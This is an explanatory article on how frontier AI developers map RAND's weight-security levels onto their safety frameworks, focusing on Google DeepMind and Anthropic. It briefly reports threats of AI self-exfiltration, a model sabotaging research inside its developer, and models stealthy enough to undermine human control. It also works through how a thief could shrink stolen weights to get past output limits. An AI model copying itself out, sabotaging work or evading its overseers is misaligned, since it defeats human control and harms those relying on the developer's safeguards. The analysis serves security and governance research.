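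In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo thought that past breaches had disproved the view that standard industry practice is enough against states. He also thought that the pessimists slightly overstated their case, because states are known to have wanted some information and failed to get it. This seems a fair reply to the pessimists. But SL3 goes well beyond standard industry practice, so breaches of ordinary companies are weaker evidence against the experts who thought SL3 would be enough.

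At the top two levels, the most controversial measures were those that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Experts disagreed widely about how useful, necessary or expensive these measures would be. Better cost estimates might have settled part of the disagreement, but in 2025 Nevo's co-author Dan Lahav still listed the cost of reaching SL3, SL4 or SL5 as a question that needed robust research.

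The experts disagreed heatedly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer can't secure its weights without cutting the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access even at the companies he thought took security most seriously.

He supported a large cut with a calculation. Suppose a chief executive is 98% confident that each of 50 employees wouldn't steal the weights. If the employees act independently, the chance that none steals them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one theft.

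Nevo called this estimate somewhat simplistic, and it depends heavily on the 98% figure. If the figure were 99.9%, the chance of a theft would be about 5% with 50 people and 26% with 300. If 98% is right, even 20 people would leave a one-in-three chance. Nobody has good data on the true figure, so experts can accept the same formula and still disagree about the number of people.

RAND compromised by limiting what people can do with their access. Its SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code with limited output, 50 to work in the isolated room and 20 to make copies. This limits copying, the most dangerous kind of access, to roughly the low tens of people that some experts wanted, while letting many more researchers keep working with the model.

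The experts also disagreed about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Nevo, who supports the limits, argues that a person can't take in more than about 100 bits per second, so a researcher who wants a chart can receive the numbers behind it and draw it on another computer.

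The opponents have a point about large public services. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits of output a day, or 12.5 gigabytes. At that rate, ChatGPT would use up a yearly allowance of 50 gigabytes within four days. RAND lets a developer spread the traffic across several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights. But a thief who controlled several of them could take a different part of the weights from each.

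A thief may not need the whole file, either. Models still work reasonably well with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, and many frontier models use only some of their parts for any given answer. In Nevo's example, a thief with a narrow purpose takes one part out of eight. Together, these reductions would shrink a one-terabyte file to about 31 gigabytes, which the thief could copy out within eight months under a limit of 50 gigabytes a year. RAND recommends that developers allow for this by setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. It also warns that the whole approach may fail if much smaller models become dangerous.

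Almost all the experts agreed on the value of confidential computing and of modern, well-run security infrastructure. Beyond that, they agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which mattered most. For example, the SL3 benchmark includes honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when someone opens it, even though many experts think honeypots don't work. Counting measures is a poor way to judge how close a developer is to a level, because a lack of honeypots may barely affect security, whereas the lack of a restricted interface leaves the weights open to any authorised employee.

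### Can anyone measure a level?

An auditor can check a benchmark much more easily than a goal. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the field has no good way to show from first principles that a system is secure, and that one of the best available tests is to have a very talented team try to steal the weights.

If the team in such a test succeeds, that shows the developer has fallen short, but a stronger attacker might still succeed where the team fails. An outside firm can plausibly imitate a criminal gang, but not an OC5 operation. Nevo has therefore proposed that US intelligence and military agencies run quarterly attack exercises against strategically important AI systems, using methods that commercial testers can't reproduce.

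RAND suggests a more modest use for the benchmarks, to which they are better suited: checking whether a developer consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level. For example, a company will struggle to defend a claim to SL3 if it lets hundreds of people read its weights directly and has no comparable safeguard. Completing the whole list removes one reason for doubt, but it does not prove that a company can stop a crime syndicate.

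Nevo hoped the levels would let policymakers without technical expertise tell a company that it is at SL3 and should move to SL5. Someone must first establish that the company is at SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, could offer only a personal estimate because the information was not public.

Experts with full access to a company's systems might still disagree about its security level. A developer that has every SL3 measure and nothing more is at SL3 by the benchmark, but an expert who thinks those measures stop every attacker would have to place it at SL5 by the goal. An expert who thinks nothing can stop an OC5 operation would deny SL5 even to a developer that had every measure on all five lists. A reported level of SL4 or SL5 therefore depends partly on whose view of state attackers the assessor accepts, and the developer would need to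 explain whether it means the benchmark or the goal.

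## How Google DeepMind assigns RAND levels to model capabilities

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, lists dangerous capabilities in its Frontier Safety Framework and recommends a RAND security level for each, with reasons. The framework is the clearest public example of this approach. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Each describes the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody took precautions.

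### From Google's own scale to RAND's

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) used its own security scale, numbered 0 to 4, and gave rough RAND equivalents for all but the lowest level.

| Google's level in 2024 | Main measures | Rough RAND equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: status quo | Industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication | None given |
| 1: controlled access | Limited access to the weights of the most valuable models | SL3 |
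| 2: lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the weights alone, with exceptions for business need | SL3 to SL4 |
| 3: high-trust developer environments | Staff can reach models only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations | SL4 |
| 4: advanced protection | People generally can't reach the weights, even jointly, and the chips support confidential computing | SL5 |

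Google had not yet decided which capability needed which level, and left that for future work. If a model approached a CCL before appropriate security was ready, Google said it would pause deployment or development, or add safeguards such as more precise tests, to keep the model from reaching the CCL without that security.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced this scale with RAND's and matched a level to each misuse threshold. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that fully automate it. The accompanying announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), explained that the levels were highest for AI research because the uncontrolled spread of such models could make it much harder for society to adapt to rapid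 progress.

The two versions use different scales, so "level 2" is easy to misread. In 2024, it meant that most staff couldn't access the weights alone, and Google equated it with SL3 or SL4. In 2025, it meant SL2, for which RAND's benchmark allows the whole development team access. Google hadn't tied its old level 2 to any capability, so it wasn't lowering an existing requirement. But Google estimated that even its old level 1, the first step above ordinary industry practice, was roughly SL3, which is higher than the level it later recommended for weapons and cyberattacks.

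Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) kept the levels but changed several of the thresholds. It extended the weapons threshold from help for "low-resourced" actors to help for "low to medium resourced" ones. It also added a threshold for harmful manipulation and assigned it SL2. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented this new threshold as one of the main changes.

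Version 3.0 made the threshold for accelerating AI research vaguer. Version 2.0 covered any model that could substantially accelerate progress, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 gives no figure and covers only a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress, so Google could have a model capable of this for some time before its policy called for SL3. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below each CCL, but outsiders no longer have a figure to help them judge whether SL3 is due.

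Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (17 April 2026) raised the security level for the three misuse thresholds from SL2 to a new "Security Level 2+" and left the two AI research thresholds at SL3 and SL4. According to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026), it was still the newest edition in late September. Google gave the higher security level little publicity. Its note on version 3.1, added to the announcement by Flynn and colleagues, covers the new early thresholds and the risk management process but not 2+.

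### The current recommendations and Google's reasons

For most of the thresholds in version 3.1, Google gives reasons both for protecting the model and for not protecting it more strongly.

| Capability threshold | Level | Why a theft would matter | Why Google doesn't go higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Weapons:** gives actors with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Defences against some of these threats are hard to build | The actors who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal weights as well as an OC3 group could |
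| **Cyber:** gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage, so the cost to innovation is probably not justified |
| **Manipulation (exploratory):** can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | No separate reason | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
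| **Acceleration of AI research:** has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 | A thief could use the model to build more powerful ones, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI | The acceleration will come from models built into larger systems and workflows, so the weights alone matter less |
| **Automation of AI research:** can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | 4 | Anyone with enough computing power could soon reach far more powerful capabilities, which could be catastrophic | No reason given, and Google accepts substantial costs to innovation |

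In these reasons, Google DeepMind weighs the harm from a theft against the cost of preventing it, but it doesn't estimate either. It describes its risk assessments as partly subjective. Because it publishes its reasons, readers can at least see which judgement to dispute.

Google accepts that states might want a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, yet recommends a security level that isn't meant to stop states. That recommendation makes sense only if defenders can use similar models to fix weaknesses before a thief exploits them with the stolen model. Someone who expects defenders to be slow could accept the rest of Google's argument and still want SL4.

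Google's reason for not going above SL3 on the acceleration of AI research is that the systems and workflows around a model produce much of the acceleration. If so, they are worth stealing too, and RAND's weight levels don't cover them. Google acknowledges that RAND didn't design its scale for the risks of AI research, but uses the scale because it is the most useful reference available. Google also expects weight security to help against a model that tries to copy itself out, a danger that RAND's classes of human attackers don't directly address.

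SL4 seems low for a model that could fully automate AI research, because a state might well make stealing such a model a top priority, and only SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations. Google's 2024 scale included a rough equivalent of SL5, but Google has never recommended SL5 for any capability. This may be partly because RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for "significant but not severe" harm. One covers weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google can't rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. Google doesn't recommend a security level for either and decides case by case what is adequate.

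### What 2+ adds to SL2

RAND has no level between SL2 and SL3. Google DeepMind defines 2+ as SL2 plus measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors", and gives examples of what those measures may include:

- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- checks of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
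- test attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries, including advanced persistent threat groups (skilled hackers, often working for states, who stay inside a network for a long time)
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at all hours

Several of these resemble RAND's benchmark for SL3, which also calls for background checks, an insider threat programme and tests by an elite team. The data checks serve a different purpose, because RAND's levels cover only theft, whereas Google extended its security goals in version 3.1 to include unauthorised changes to a model. So a developer could meet RAND's SL3 and still lack something on Google's list for 2+.

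Google's examples for level 2+ don't include the SL3 measures that most directly stop an employee from taking the weights: keeping a small number of centrally managed copies, restricting how staff work with them, and requiring a second person's approval for sensitive changes. Google appears to vet and monitor its staff at 2+, but its description of level 3 also includes preventing unilateral access and exfiltration. An employee who passed the checks and then decided to steal the weights might therefore find it easier at 2+, though Google's list is not exhaustive.

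The goals of SL3 and 2+ are much harder to tell apart. RAND's OC3 consists of insiders and criminal syndicates with about $1 million, which is close to Google's description of the attackers that 2+ addresses. RAND says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" them, while Google says only that its extra measures are "designed to address" the risks they pose. So 2+ may mean some protection against OC3 attackers, but not enough to expect to stop them.

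Google aligns its levels with RAND's goals and principles rather than its benchmarks, which RAND allows. But 2+ and SL3 differ most clearly in their concrete measures. If Google judges its security only by which attackers it defends against, it needs to say how often a 2+ system should stop an OC3 attack and how that differs from SL3.

Google's reasons for the weapons threshold don't explain the change either. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind justified stopping at SL2 by arguing that the people a weapons-capable model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it as an OC3 group could. Version 3.1 repeats this argument almost word for word, but recommends a level aimed at attackers much like OC3. The argument can still explain why Google doesn't recommend SL3, but alone it suggests that SL2 was enough. The reasons for cyber and manipulation are also essentially unchanged. In the list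 of changes, Google says that 2+ is meant to protect against non-state actors and insiders, but doesn't explain why the earlier level was no longer enough.

There are good arguments for a half-step between SL2 and SL3. The gap is wide, since an OC3 operation may have a hundred times the budget of an OC2 attacker. A company with an insider-threat programme and demanding test attacks, but no restricted interface for its weights, gets the same SL2 rating from RAND's scale as a company with only the ordinary SL2 measures. A label such as 2+ lets the first company show that it has done more, and it might encourage companies to improve their security in stages.

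The label "2+" is useful for comparison only if every developer means the same thing by it. Google lists measures that 2+ "may include", so another developer could use the label for half of those measures or for a different set. An outsider can safely take 2+ to mean at least SL2, but nothing more precise. If each company added its own half-steps, readers would again have to study each company's definitions, which RAND designed its scale to make unnecessary.

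### When Google can accept a different level

Google doesn't always have to follow the table. Under version 3.1, it can continue developing or deploying a model that has reached a CCL if the weights have the recommended level of security, or if it "otherwise" judges their security adequate. For example, Google DeepMind says it might judge security adequate if the model's security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

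Both examples were already in version 3.0. Version 3.1 adds that Google may base the judgement on "mitigations already in place". This could mean that Google can rely on existing measures if they match those protecting similar models, or that existing measures might be enough without any such comparison. On the second reading, Google could decide that a model's security needed no improvement even after the model crossed a threshold.

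Version 3.1 is stricter in another respect. Google DeepMind introduced its 2025 conditions with "for example", which left room for grounds it hadn't listed. The 2026 text drops those words, so a model has to meet the listed conditions, although the one about adequate security remains very flexible.

Google can also adjust the recommended levels themselves, and the grounds for doing so have changed. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it might do this if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, the comparison has been with publicly available models that have weaker security, including any that have demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Google could therefore choose a lower level for a model similar to one of these, because a thief could get the same abilities elsewhere.

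The exception for open release is easier to defend, and RAND also leaves published models out of scope. But the exception means that a model could reach the weapons threshold and have no weight security if Google decided that the benefits of publishing it outweighed the risks.

Once a model reaches one of the misuse thresholds, Google requires adequate weight security both for further development and for external deployment, but it requires measures against misuse only before external deployment. The condition on development resembles G42's rule that it must pause development if it can't reach the required security level. Earlier versions of Google's framework were more explicit about pausing. Version 1.0 said Google would pause or add protocols, and version 2.0 said Google's response "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 set conditions for continuing without saying what happens if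 a model fails them, although a pause seems to follow.

Google may also wait until a model reaches a threshold before deciding on specific measures, so that it can consider the threats at the time. This could leave it too little time to reach the higher security levels. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that the security it expects developers to need will take time to build, and measures such as isolating the weights can't be added in a few weeks.

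### Recommendations for the whole field

Google DeepMind presents the levels in its table as the minimum that all frontier developers should apply, and says its own security may often exceed them. It stresses that the whole field must adopt SL4 for the automation of AI research. It argues that one company's protection achieves little if thieves can steal an equivalent model from another, and calls this a collective-action problem.

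Suppose three developers have equivalent models, and each has an independent 30% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen that year is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5%, the chance falls to about 53%, and if all three do, it falls to about 14%. Joint action helps far more, as Google says, but one developer acting alone still reduces the risk. Acting alone would help less if thieves switched to the less secure developers, and more if that developer's model were well ahead of the others.

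Google's exception for matching similar models could make joint action harder. The exception prevents a company from falling behind its competitors, but if all three developers adopted it, none would have to act first. Each could cite the other two and keep its risk at 30%.

Google DeepMind's position has become firmer in one way. In version 2.0, it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that warning in version 3.0, but still said that the measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

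A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, assessed version 3.1 in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The author welcomed 2+ as a stronger standard, particularly because people increasingly see insiders as a serious risk to frontier AI companies, but mainly criticised the framework on accountability. Google says it may involve external experts "as needed", but doesn't say when it would do so, what they would see or what role they would have. Its new governance section doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The author contrasted this with Anthropic's promise to seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

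These criticisms apply especially to the adequacy exceptions, which the assessment doesn't discuss. When Google judges that a lower level is enough, the public can't find out who made the decision or what evidence they had. Google tests its security with simulated break-ins and other methods. For models that reach a CCL, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, but it describes this as part of assessing deployment measures, not weight security.

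### What the Gemini reports disclose

Google publishes reports comparing its models with the thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from when version 3.0 of the framework was in effect, covers weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and AI research. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

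Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Parts of the research are becoming automated, but humans remain involved. If that is right, Google hasn't reached either of the AI research thresholds, and its framework doesn't yet call for SL3 or SL4. This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as substantial acceleration, and Google has given no figure for that since version 2.0 of the framework.

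The Argon report also assesses the model against the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds, and tests its safeguards against cyber, chemical and biological misuse. Its chapter on safety and security mitigations has headings for training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, control of AI systems and access for trusted users, but no separate heading for protecting the weights.

The framework doesn't commit Google to publishing the security level of any model. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments, which may include its plans for reducing the risk. It may also consider telling other organisations. If Google announced that a Gemini model had crossed the weapons threshold, the public would know that Google recommends level 2+ for such a model, but Google would still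 have to tell them whether the weights had that protection or whether it had judged something else adequate.

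## How Anthropic moved from its own security tiers to RAND Level 4 as advice to the industry

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. For more than two years, it graded its safeguards on its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In February 2026, it stopped using ASLs to set requirements for future models and began recommending RAND's SL4 to the whole industry, but it doesn't promise to follow that recommendation if other developers don't.

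The first ASLs described both models and safeguards. Anthropic separated the two in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). After that, it used capability thresholds to classify models, and an ASL was a set of safeguards. Each ASL had a deployment standard to guard against misuse by users and a security standard to guard against tampering and theft of the weights.

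### Whom ASL-3 security was meant to stop

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, required the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that reached either of two capability thresholds. One was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The other was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

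To meet the standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic listed the attackers it meant, and most of them roughly match one of RAND's attacker classes.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 security? | Closest RAND class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist groups and corporate spies | Yes | Up to OC3, depending on the size of the operation |
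| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | Probably OC3 or below |
| Employees without access to the systems that process the weights | Yes | OC3 or below |
| Employees who have that access or can request it | No | OC3 |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No | Mostly OC4 and OC5 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks from unknown software flaws | No | Probably OC4 |

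Anthropic included "internal employees" in its list of covered attackers, but in a footnote it promised robust controls only against "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from staff without access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore did not cover employees with that access, who could copy the weights most easily.

Earlier versions had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic justified the wider exclusion separately for each threshold. For a weapons-capable model, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using the model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, is more likely to cause that than a theft, and few employees could carry out a theft. For a model that automates research, Anthropic saw the main danger as the model itself sabotaging work inside the company,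 which doesn't require a theft.

The argument about weapons is incomplete because a single employee who published the weights would also give many people a model without safeguards. Anthropic couldn't recall the published file, whereas it could fix a jailbreak. Nevo's calculation also suggests that having few employees with access doesn't make theft unlikely.

### Where ASL-3 differs from SL3

ASL-3 security most resembles RAND's SL3. Both are meant to stop organised crime, and neither is meant to stop a capable state that has chosen the developer as a target. Many of the measures are similar too. Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, lists the controls it planned in October 2024. They include:

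- approval by more than one person, and only temporary access to the weights
- research tools that work without direct access to the weights
- an insider threat programme
- fake model weights that reveal an intruder who opens them

RAND's SL3 benchmark has counterparts to all of these. Anthropic also expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks, which is comparable to the security team in RAND's benchmark. Version 2.2 refers to RAND's report as guidance to follow "where appropriate".

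SL3 also covers insiders with access to sensitive systems, so a developer that met only the goal of ASL-3 would have to report SL2 on RAND's scale, even if many of its measures came from the SL3 list. Anthropic may have been better protected than its stated goal implied, because requiring two people to approve access also hinders a dishonest employee.

Anthropic also sorted attackers by the kind of organisation they belong to, whereas RAND sorts them by the resources behind a particular operation. Suppose a state assigns ten people and $1 million to stealing Claude's weights, without using its wider infrastructure. RAND could class this operation as OC3, so an SL3 system should stop it. ASL-3 does not cover it, because a state is deliberately targeting Anthropic.

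The two scales also differ in why they exclude some attackers. Anthropic's choice, unlike RAND's for SL3, depended on a judgement about the model. Anthropic excluded the strongest groups because it expected its tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

### The first model under ASL-3

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, the same month it narrowed the insider clause, and released Claude Opus 4 as the first model under it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't needed these protections, but the company had started building them because it thought its next models might. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it, so applying ASL-3 didn't in itself mean that Opus 4 could help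 a novice build a weapon.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic planned audits, independent checks of its threat assessment, and tests by well-known outside experts, but none of the reviewers had the final say. If the company couldn't meet the security standard or find an equivalent interim measure, it would delete the model's weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

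For more dangerous models, version 2.2 referred to an ASL-4 Security Standard that would protect against theft by states. Anthropic expected to need it for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. For models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, it required ASL-4 security as a minimum and thought stronger security might be necessary. It never published a detailed definition of ASL-4.

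### Plans for Anthropic, recommendations for everyone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the required safeguards with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. Anthropic calls the second list its "north star" but says it can't commit to it unilaterally.

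Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, presents the two lists side by side for each threshold. They compare as follows on security.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known types of weapon:** significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside applications and software updates |
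| **Novel weapons:** replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses of the model | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** has enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out such sabotage, with no RAND level for the weights |
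| **Automated research:** fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams | Research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and central records of AI development that AI systems check for threats | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and protection against insiders with the greatest access |

Anthropic appears to promise more than it recommends to the industry for known types of weapon, since ASL-3 is meant to stop organised crime as well as opportunists. For novel weapons and automated research, it recommends protection against states but promises only ASL-3 and a programme of work.

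The change helped outsiders because SL4 has a published definition and a list of suggested measures, whereas nobody could look up what ASL-4 security meant. Google DeepMind also recommends SL4 for the full automation of AI research, so readers can see that the two companies roughly agree about that capability. But outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to a promise to reach that level of security.

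The recommendation for automated research is also harder to satisfy than "SL4" suggests. Anthropic wants developers to argue that theft, even by teams backed by top-tier states, wouldn't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. SL4 seems low for that, as it does in Google's framework, because only SL5 is meant to withstand a state's top-priority operations. Feasibility may explain the choice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI assessment by Williams and Freund, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, has argued that standards such as SL5 aren't currently possible.

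The recommendation is much stricter about insiders than ASL-3 was. It would have developers restrict even their chief executive and most privileged engineers, so that none of them could alter a model without permission or use one to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without changing the references to SL4. Most of the revisions concern oversight and the thresholds. Version 3.0 set the novel-weapons threshold at significant help with weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3, in May, lowered the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information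 is too sensitive to share so widely.

### Attackers bound by a safety regime

Anthropic adds a condition to SL4 that RAND's work does not have. It says a developer should choose its security level based on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. In the part on automated research, Anthropic writes that those bound by such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model ...".

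The reasoning is presumably that a thief who must follow the same safety rules as the victim can do little extra harm with a stolen model. If inspectors could make every developer in a group of countries test its models, restrict their use and guard their weights, a developer that stole another's model would have to apply the same safeguards, although the victim would lose a commercial advantage. The remaining danger would come from attackers outside the group. SL3 might be enough if the most capable of these were a crime syndicate, but developers would still need SL4 or more if a leading state stayed outside.

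The required level could therefore change even if the model stayed the same. A treaty might lower it, and its collapse might raise it.

A lot depends on the word "credible", which Anthropic doesn't define. A state that joined the regime while planning to break its rules would be one of the most dangerous attackers, yet developers would have stopped preparing for it. Developers would need confidence that inspectors could detect cheating and that other members would respond before the cheater could use what it had stolen.

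### Why Anthropic won't commit alone

Anthropic, like Google DeepMind, points to a collective-action problem. If one developer paused to put protections in place while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

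In a footnote to version 2.2 of the old policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund conclude that the earlier commitments were always conditional in principle, but that the starting point has changed. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead, rather than from strong ones that it could weaken if competitors did less.

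They think this weakens Anthropic's future security commitments, though not the protections already in place. They are more worried that Anthropic no longer implies it will pause when it can't keep risks acceptable. In their view, a pause would have shown the public and governments that the company took the danger seriously, and a report describing an unacceptable risk probably would not have the same effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

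According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky defends the new policy by stressing how much effort ASL-3 took. In Anthropic's view, the old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund find much of this persuasive. They think Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They came to view the new policy more positively as they studied it, partly because Anthropic now has to publish its security goals and regular reports on overall risk.

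Mowshowitz is much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objecting that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. He sees almost no meaningful commitments left about which models the company will release. Outside reviewers provide a partial check, but Anthropic is only required to use them when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or when its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, asks for a review. Reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't block a decision.

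The collective-action argument is stronger for pausing than for security spending. A developer that pauses may lose its position within months, while one that hires more security staff gives up some money and speed. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals whatever its competitors did. Such a promise would not have guaranteed SL4, but outsiders could have checked it.

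### What competitors could oblige Anthropic to do

Some of Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on other developers. They use the term "highly capable" for a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic distinguishes three situations:

- If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations. It will delay development and deployment until it has one or loses its lead.
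- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that strong argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection. It will again delay as needed.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two could in effect commit Anthropic to something like SL4, but both require evidence that is hard to get because developers keep their unreleased models and most details of their security secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. Neither of the first two obliges Anthropic to delay in what may be the most likely case, where several companies have similar models and at least one has poor security.

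### Security goals in the roadmap

Anthropic describes its security work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it can change and doesn't treat as hard commitments. The broadest security goal in the October 2026 edition is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic wants to harden its systems against theft and tampering, and in October it added the physical security of its data centres to the goal. In its summary of the goal, Anthropic doesn't equate the result with a RAND level. By 1 January 2027, it also aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

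More ambitious research projects address the best-resourced attackers. *Previous goals*, an archive of Anthropic's roadmap, shows that the candidates in February included a study of confidential computing, which RAND lists for SL4, and a trial in which nobody would work with the raw weights. By April, the company had chosen two other projects.

The first was a small-scale imitation of Anthropic's research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months to move resources to more immediate improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. RAND's SL5 benchmark depends on an isolated network.

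By October, Anthropic had built prototypes and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, but it had done little on the matching physical security. It planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon, and had begun using other controls from the project. This is more encouraging than its view in May, but isolating the computers that answer queries is a smaller task than isolating a whole research operation.

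The second project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, so that an attacker can't secretly replace or modify the model. Anthropic built a working prototype and now attaches digital signatures to all its internal model traffic. It has found one harmless fault using the signatures. These checks do little to stop someone from copying the weights.

### The threshold decision of November 2026

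Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet its automated-research threshold. The first is that the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. This doubling must be plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration.

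Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If developers normally tripled both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined yearly gain would be 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so Anthropic would look for roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year.

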